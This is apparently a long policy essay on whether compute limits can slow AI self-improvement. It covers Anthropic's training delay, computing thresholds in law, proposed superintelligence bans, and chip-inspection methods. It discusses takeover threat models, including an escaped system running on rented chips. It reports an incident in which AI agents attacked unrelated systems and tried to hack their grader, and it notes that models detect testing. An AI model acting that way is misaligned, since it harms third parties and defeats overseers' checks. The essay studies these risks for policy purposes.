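Chips are also physical objects that a few companies make and an inspector can count, whereas an algorithm can fit in a small file. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so few organisations can own one, and the number may soon fall. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with a semiconductor analyst, discusses how Anthropic and OpenAI could control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from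 each chip and can outbid everyone else.

However, counting chips does not show what they are used for. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. An inspector could find a data centre and still not know whether it was serving customers or training a successor model.

Compute also makes the most extreme timetables implausible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that AI will modify its own code continuously and shorten the innovation timeline "from months to literally seconds". Small edits to a program may well take seconds, but a training run that now takes 100 days would have to become 8.6 million times as efficient to finish in one second on the same chips. That gain equals about seven years of algorithmic progress at tenfold a year,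 the highest estimate of the recent rate. It may be possible, since it falls within Davidson and Houlden's range for how far software can improve, but an AI system would have to make nearly all of that progress while its training runs still took hours, days or months.

The order in which AI takes over different kinds of work can support either side. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will automate software research first and chip production last. Someone who sees compute as the main concern can argue that people will therefore still run the chip factories while software is improving fastest. Someone more concerned about control can reply that this fast period may be over before the factories matter.

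### What a fixed budget buys

AI can do more with a fixed number of chips as time passes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT‑5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

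At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 AI workers of a certain ability pays for 13,000 after one year and 169,000 after two. Other estimates give smaller or larger numbers:

| Yearly fall in cost | Workers after one year | Workers after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (scores that AI first reached two years before) | 4,700 | 22,000 |
| 5-fold (low estimate in *The Price of Progress*) | 5,000 | 25,000 |
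| 10-fold (high estimate in *The Price of Progress*) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 13-fold (average of the five tests) | 13,000 | 169,000 |
| 19-fold (fastest fall, in mathematics) | 19,000 | 361,000 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the five- to tenfold fall in prices it reports to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another, so the measured rate depends heavily on the test. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at 66 percent a quarter, and that the rate slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later, possibly because companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

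The dispute over compute concerns only the part of the fall in price that would continue on the same chips. Computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, and dividing the 13-fold estimate by that leaves a tenfold fall each year. The 1,000 workers would become at most 10,000 after one year and 100,000 after two. The true numbers are probably lower, because some of the fall comes from thinner profit margins. Nils Lehr, a commenter on the post, says that investors may also be subsidising the prices. Another commenter thinks the cost of finished, open-ended work must be falling much more slowly than the cost of test answers, because it includes paying for failed attempts and human checks.

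These are also costs of running models, not of training them. Pretraining has become about three times as efficient each year, so after two years the same number of chips would support the equivalent of a training run nine times larger, but a workforce perhaps a hundred times larger. A freeze on chips would therefore hold back new and more capable models for longer than it would limit the number of copies of existing ones.

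### Why control might come first

Someone who worries mainly about control can accept everything above and still think that existing chips are enough for a disaster. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the number of AI agents that could soon exist is nearly two billion, if they all run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Abilities also spread to small machines. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. If that continues, any dangerous ability that depends on the model alone will be within reach of ordinary hardware about a year after it first appears.

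This evidence is indirect. Cheap models are less capable than the best ones, two billion is an upper bound, and a small model can match an older large one on tests but still do worse on long, difficult projects. Still, the evidence suggests that a limit on new chips would come too late to prevent very large numbers of agents.

Another reason chip ownership is a weak safeguard is that it restrains an AI system only while people decide what the chips do. In Anthropic's third future, the company has handed most of those decisions to the system, because the purpose is to let it run experiments and train its successor. The owners could still take the chips back in principle, but they would have to notice that something was wrong and be willing to stop while their competitors continued.

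The warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano in November 2026 were mostly about control. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience he had assumed for most of his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the task to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

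Christiano, who gave the lectures, helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He began the lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

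Christiano gave more figures in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November in which he spoke as a private citizen. He thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. He puts the risk of takeover over that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. These are personal judgements, with no calculation that others could check. Hinton and Christiano are worth hearing because they developed the methods in question, but other experts in the field expect much slower progress.

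Christiano has considered the argument about chips and doesn't find it reassuring. In the second lecture he compared AI research to mathematics, where he thinks AI's advances in October had surpassed those of the previous decade. In *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Nichols (2026) reports that Christiano called machine learning "messier" than mathematics and more limited by compute. But Christiano thinks the far greater investment in machine learning could make up for this. He accepted that progress must slow eventually, but saw no evidence that it would within four years.

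The comparison is weakest where compute matters most, because checking a proof takes little compute, while testing an idea about training may need a large experiment. Christiano's view therefore depends on AI systems either learning enough from small experiments or having plenty of chips. The second is quite plausible for the leading companies, since the supply of chips has grown recently.

### A developer's data centres and a thousand rented chips

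How much protection limited computing power provides depends heavily on where an AI system is running. A system that people no longer controlled might still be using its developer's data centres, or it might have only scattered rented chips. The data centres would give it at least a thousand times as much computing power as the rented chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, this would rent 1.5 to 3 million H100s for the whole quarter. The comparison below is between 1.5 million H100s and an arbitrary 1,000 rented at $3 an hour. For simplicity, it assumes that each chip runs one copy of the model and works at 40 percent of its rated speed.

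| | Developer's data centres | Scattered rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100s or the equivalent | 1.5 million | 1,000 |
| Cost per year | about $40 billion | about $26 million |
| Copies running at once | 1.5 million | 1,000 |
| Copies on the same chips after two years, if efficiency rises tenfold a year | 150 million | 100,000 |
| Time for a training run of 10^26 operations | 2 days | 8 years |

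Both training times are underestimates. No company would devote all its chips to one run, and training on the rented chips would be even slower because chips in different places exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building. This matters less for separate copies of a finished model, which don't need to exchange as much data.

A training run of 10^26 operations was at the frontier in 2025, and newer models may need more, so a system confined to 1,000 chips could not train a leading successor in any useful time. It could still do some research, but its discoveries would be of limited use to it without the hardware for a large run.

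Falling costs would narrow the gap slowly. If running a model of a given ability gets 13 times cheaper each year, it takes nearly three years before $26 million buys what $40 billion buys today. If it gets five times cheaper each year, it takes four and a half years. By then the developer's systems would also have improved, and so would its defenses.

This comparison supports the view that compute is the main safety concern, but only when the system runs on rented chips. Inside the developer's data centres, chips limit the system very little, and whoever directs it has 1.5 million of them rather than 1,000. The comparison also doesn't measure how much harm 1,000 copies could do without training a successor. That depends on what the model can already do.

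### Control of chips as part of control of the system

Controlling an AI system's computing power is one way to control the system. Losing control of a system means losing the ability to correct it, limit it or stop it. People can limit a system by rationing its chips, or stop it by switching them off. An argument that people are safe because they control the chips assumes that they still have control, so it can't also show that control is unimportant.

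This view seems right but incomplete, because people can control the chips and still be unable to use that power well. Christiano told Patel that the laboratories' methods of assessing risk are probably not good enough to detect when things start to go wrong. He also thinks that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have serious drawbacks, partly because someone might steal the model. A stolen copy would keep running elsewhere even if the developer switched off every chip it owned.

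A shortage of chips also can't correct a system's goals, though a badly aligned model is less dangerous on few chips than on many. A shortage can give people more time, as in the example of the monthly and three-monthly generations. Christiano thinks that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, so he would presumably value that time highly.

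In November, Ege Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil had helped make the original case that a limited supply of chips would prevent a software-only explosion. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Both thought that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Another of their main disagreements, which the supply of chips would not settle, was about how well future AI systems would treat people, and whether the fact that present ones mostly seem nice is much evidence of that.

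Christiano proposes that the laboratories pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the proposal more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. That pause could last far longer, because a company can strengthen its security with known techniques but nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

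Such a pause would slow improvements in algorithms, while a limit on chips slows the growth of hardware. At recent rates, if the laboratories stopped looking for better algorithms but kept buying chips, effective compute would still grow four- to fivefold a year. If they stopped adding chips but kept improving their algorithms, it would grow about threefold, or less if many of the gains depend on larger training runs. By these estimates, a freeze on chips would slow growth somewhat more, and outsiders could check it more easily. But the research would continue, with AI systems doing more and more of it.

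## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, two weeks after Christiano's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft.

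Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

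Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) treats this pause as the main news. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company also will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

### The case for slowing down

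Amodei (2026) made the general argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

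Amodei thinks that earlier calls to slow down, from 2023 onwards, made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show how alignment fails, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

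His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The November essay adds an outline for legislation, including a legal version of the 14-day wait that would initially last 60 to 90 days.

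### Which compute the measures restrain

Postponing the run limits training compute, but Anthropic can still test ideas in smaller runs and keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

The pause in general release limits the compute used to serve customers. In the short run this may leave more chips for research, but it also delays revenue that would pay for new ones.

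The 14-day wait restricts inference compute for AI research only by limiting which model may run on it. Anthropic can still run the previous model on as many chips as before, and it can use the new model for alignment research from the first day.

None of these measures limits the compute available for experiments, which sceptics of a software-only explosion consider the scarcest input, but moving 100 people takes labour away from capabilities research.

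### How six weeks shrinks to days

On 1 December the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published an estimate of the delay's effect. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

If research continues during the six-week delay, the feedback loop slows mainly because Anthropic's researchers use an older model for longer. If the new model would have made research 10 percent faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about four days.

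Some of that loss is temporary, because the January run can use the better algorithms and additional chips that become available during the six-week delay. Effective compute is growing 12- to 15-fold a year, so a run that starts six weeks later should produce a model that scores about two points higher on Epoch AI's index. The next model would arrive late but be more capable than planned, and the one after that might arrive on schedule.

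Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang. It builds up while a restriction is in force and allows rapid catch-up growth afterwards. They were discussing an OpenAI proposal to limit how well pretrained models may predict text, but the same reasoning applies to a delay. They also find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case Anthropic could automate its research without the postponed run.

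Anthropic could use the chips intended for that run for experiments instead. If the run would have taken about a tenth of the company's research and development compute, as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, this would raise its experiment compute by about a ninth. With the exponent of 0.45 that Tadepalli used, software progress would be about 5 percent faster, which adds up to two extra days of progress over six weeks. That would cancel most of the delay that the AI Futures Project estimates. If Anthropic uses the chips for alignment, it doesn't get this gain, but it can still move them back later. Larsen and colleagues call this a compute overhang.

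These calculations are simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, and the first depends heavily on how good the postponed model would have been. If it sped up all of Anthropic's research 1.8 times, as Fable 5 did for participants in METR's small experiment, Anthropic would lose almost 19 days of progress in six weeks without it, before any catching up. An estimate of two or three days is plausible only if the postponed model is a modest improvement for researchers or the company catches up quickly.

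The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. A hundred people can do more than 11 person-years of work in six weeks. Better protection for the weights is more useful if it is ready before the model exists, even if the model arrives only slightly later.

### Waiting before each new model joins the research

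The 14-day wait could matter more than the longer delay because it applies again to each new frontier model. Lifland's group estimated its effect on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
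|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60- to 90-day wait) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60- to 90-day wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The first two rows are medians from wide distributions. They also hold only if a company keeps to the wait throughout the period of fastest progress, and Anthropic has promised only to try it as an experiment. Lifland's group generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model.

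Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. This may also explain why the delays grow for later milestones. Two weeks matter little when models improve slowly, but if AI research were moving ten times as fast, a two-week-old model would be behind by about 20 weeks of progress at today's pace.

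Even 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, but it would add substantially to the time that some recent forecasts allow. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and argues that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive slowing within six to 12 months.

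### Too little, or too much for one company

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's promise is absurdly small. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a takeover. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do, because he believes a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to take any chance of delaying that destruction.

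Lifland's objection is more strategic. His group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. A determined attempt at an international agreement would follow. If that failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

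Amodei argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He also argues that a leading company can make others more careful by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate.

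RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, defends Amodei with a hypothetical bet. In it, the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and 60 percent if a competitor does, so the chance falls by 20 points if Anthropic drops out and the others continue. But the comparison assumes that Anthropic's withdrawal would not slow anyone else down. With these numbers, stopping would be worthwhile if it had a better than even chance of producing a general pause that was certain to end well.

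Companies also have options between continuing and dropping out for good. Weeks before the announcement, Irving (2026) proposed in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. He thinks this may be easier than promising to pause if others do, because keeping that promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about competitors. Like the pause Irving proposed, Anthropic's delay is limited and came with a transfer of staff, but research on capabilities continues.

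The opposite objection is that even this delay may lose Anthropic its lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from more than a thousand employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

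A lead of that size leaves some room for a delay. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) argues that the United States could slow down for a month without falling behind China if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinated. In a reply, StanislavKrym notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that an American model first exceeded on 23 April. A six-week delay is less than a quarter of that six-month gap. Amodei also relies on chip export controls to preserve the lead.

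If the AI Futures Project is right about the two or three days, the delay can't give rivals much of a technical lead either. The commercial risk is greater, because customers compare available models and a competitor may release a better one first. Investors seemed untroubled. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading.

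### Keeping the best model out of research

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a more radical version of the waiting period, in which the laboratory with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else would have access to it (quoted in Willison 2026). He argued that the frontier would then by definition stop advancing, and that no single company would gain a dangerous advantage.

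Howard wants to open self-improvement up to as many people as possible, not slow it down. He made the proposal to show what a leader that favoured slowing down ought to accept. Anthropic had just announced that its new model would secretly give less effective help with building rival frontier models. The company withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule. A laboratory in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop using its own best model, while the former leader could use that model to catch up. The rule would slow progress most if the second laboratory were far behind, but the leading American companies are close together. It would also be hard to enforce when companies keep their best models unreleased, because outsiders could not be sure who was ahead.

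Anthropic's November measures share the idea that a leader should hold back its newest model from research, but distribute access very differently. The company's own researchers may use a new model for any purpose after 14 days, while the public has to wait until the filters are good enough. This reduces the risk of misuse but could widen the gap in power that worried Howard.

### How to tell whether the delay worked

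A delay of two or three days is too short to show up in test scores. At the recent rate, three days of progress is about a seventh of a point on Epoch AI's index. If the next model is much later or weaker than expected, that would be evidence that the delay was longer than estimated, but many ordinary training problems could have the same effect.

Anthropic's use of the time would provide better evidence. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If Anthropic published the standard it had set and outside evaluators confirmed that the company met it before training began, the delay would have achieved its stated purpose. Tests of whether the new model misbehaves less than its predecessors would also help, though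 current models often suspect they are being tested.

Archimedes, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on later training anyway. Evaluators could check this by comparing the original schedule and chip allocation with records of actual chip use. Jurkovic wants outsiders to measure how companies divide their compute, but Anthropic dropped a check of this kind from METR's assessment.

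The 14-day wait could provide evidence about AI self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct data on how much more research a company can do when its models improve. Anthropic will have two weeks in which a better model exists but its capabilities researchers still use the old one. If it recorded their progress before and after they switched, it could estimate how much the new model speeds them up. Data from one switch would probably be too noisy, since people need time to learn what a new model can do, but data from several might be enough.

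## Laws and proposals that limit computing power

Anthropic can shorten its delay or drop its 14-day wait at any time, because no law requires either. Two laws in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, use computing power to determine which developers have special duties, but neither limits how much computing power a company may use.

### Thresholds based on training compute

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

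California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer above it must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries matter for self-improvement because a company can use a model to do research for months before releasing it. The EU's duties generally don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

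Congress could extend California's approach to the whole country. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines many of the same terms as the California law, including "large frontier developer", and adds independent verification organisations.

A training threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate how much computation a run will use before it starts. It also spares small companies, because runs that large are expensive. With H100 chips working at 40 percent of their rated speed and costing $1.50 to $3 an hour each, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million to $21 million, and a run of 10^26 costs ten times that.

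But both laws count operations one model at a time, so they don't cover most experiments. By Epoch AI's breakdown, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute outside the final training runs. At the same prices and speed, that would buy more than 2 × 10^27 operations, over 20 times California's threshold. The real number was lower because experiments leave chips idle more often. The EU does count the computing used to make artificial training data for a model, but a company could still divide a budget of that size among thousands of experiments without any of them reaching either threshold.

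Inference escapes too. A developer has the same duties whether it runs ten copies of a finished model as researchers or a million.

Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models while staying below the computing-power thresholds. If pretraining efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take 10^25 in about two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate for the whole process of making a model, the same reduction will take one year. The leading companies will mostly stay above the thresholds because they use efficiency gains to train better models, but a company content to match last year's best model may not.

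The Commission can change its threshold, and a California agency will recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027. Neither has a reliable estimate of yearly efficiency gains to follow. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change the results almost tenfold. Over two years, a regulator would have to cut its threshold to a ninth of its present level to keep up with a threefold yearly gain, or to a hundredth to keep up with a tenfold one.

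### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would regulate AI systems by what they can do, however little computing power they need. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that at least matches people at a broad range of mental tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

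The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

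The bill's clause on precursors to superintelligence matters most for self-improvement. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the clause lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

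Reason objects that this would outlaw existing AI. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already do both. It is debatable whether METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August its AI systems were completing 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

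Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to stop the leading developers. That is a good defence of the pause, but a weaker one of the ban on possession, which on its face would apply to a business using a coding assistant as well as to the company that trained it. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, not only intentional ones. The trait is so loosely defined that a developer might not know whether it was breaking the law.

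Gary Marcus, who in June had doubted Anthropic's claims about self-improvement, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needs an AI agency. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill makes international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not they were in place.

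Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti also reports that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Congress had not passed it by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. British lawmakers have also proposed a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

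As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable systems while staying under a limit on training computation. A ban based on abilities covers those systems too, but somebody has to measure the abilities. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate would set up a federal programme to test how likely advanced systems are to reach superintelligence or escape human control, and to prepare options as drastic as nationalisation. Such tests are harder than counting the operations used in training, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

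### A ban on self-improvement alone

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI". In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement an important priority for the next Congress. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation, and he thought it might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. By early December, Casar had not published a text of the skinny bill.

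Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place.

The effect of a ban on AI self-improvement would depend almost entirely on how the law defined self-improvement. Under the broadest definition, leading companies could no longer use AI to write most of their code. Under the narrowest, which requires a system that designs its own successor, the ban would not affect the current acceleration of AI research until a company was close to fully automating it. An intermediate law could limit how much of the research AI does, but inspectors would then have to judge how much of an idea came from the model and how much from the person using it. Counting the chips that run the AI systems doing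 the research would be easier.

### Limits on data centres and on research

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would stop construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. Companies could still put better chips in their existing buildings. AI chips do about 40 percent more work per watt each year, so even if a company replaced every chip annually, the computing power of a building with a fixed power supply would grow only 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for the world's stock of AI computing power. But a company could move its existing chips from serving customers to research at any time, or use data centres abroad.

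A cap on research compute would apply directly to that shift. Tadepalli wants such rules because he thinks extra experiment compute caused a large part of Anthropic's acceleration.

In his formula, if AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive and experiment compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. If a cap freezes experiment compute instead, progress is still 2.1 times as fast. To cancel the gain, the government would have to cut experiment compute by more than four fifths. These figures depend on his assumption about how labour and compute combine. If the two are strong complements, a freeze would remove more of the acceleration.

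The productivity gain would not stay at four either. A cap on experiments alone would leave a company free to run more AI researchers. A cap on all research compute would limit the chips those researchers run on, but more of them could run on each chip as efficiency improves. More efficient training also reduces the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, as Davidson argued in the dispute over fixed chips. Either cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

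Barnett's catalogue of past discoveries is the main evidence against relying on caps, since many of the methods in it needed very little computing power. But he considered caps on single projects, and tested only whether a discovery would still have been possible. A cap on a company's total computing power would also force the company to choose between projects, which could slow discoveries even if it didn't prevent them. Barnett's evidence does rule out a cap that stops research while leaving chips for any other use.

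This may be why he also co-wrote, with three others, a draft treaty that limits research as well as chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

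At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden group of chips could not easily break the training limit. The same chips could repeat the experiments behind the transformer in less than two hours. The limit on research is meant to cover such small experiments, but it is the hardest part to enforce. Governments would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also have to decide which papers on efficiency were dangerous, even though the same methods make harmless products cheaper.

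### How inspectors could check a limit

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip, starting with the few companies that make them. It could reveal missing chips or a company that had more than it declared. It would be most useful for limits on the total stock, such as export controls or the draft treaty's rule about groups of chips. Chips sold before the registry began would be hard to trace, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China. A registry also wouldn't show what any chip is calculating.

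Inspecting data centres would catch some of what a registry missed, because large sites need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI converted the total power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. An inspector could do the same for an undeclared site and then count the machines inside. Power alone gives only a rough figure, since an inspector who assumed the chips were a year older than they were would underestimate their output by more than a quarter. Counting the chips also wouldn't show what share of them was used for research.

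Only reports on workloads could show whether a company was using its chips for AI research or to serve customers. The company would record how many chips each job used, for how long and for what purpose, and inspectors would check a sample. A large pretraining run is fairly easy to recognise, since thousands of chips work together for weeks and exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers. A chip that runs a model for an employee doing research does the same work as one that runs it for a customer. Inspectors would need account records to tell the two apart, and a company could cheat by running its research through an account that looked like a customer's.

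In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a check that could expose large secret training runs. Chips would occasionally save a trace of the model weights in their memory, and the company would keep records of its training runs. An inspector could then rerun part of a declared run to see whether it produced the same weights. The check would be much less practical for thousands of short experiments. It also would not show whether a finished model was doing research, because the model's weights are the same whatever it is working on.

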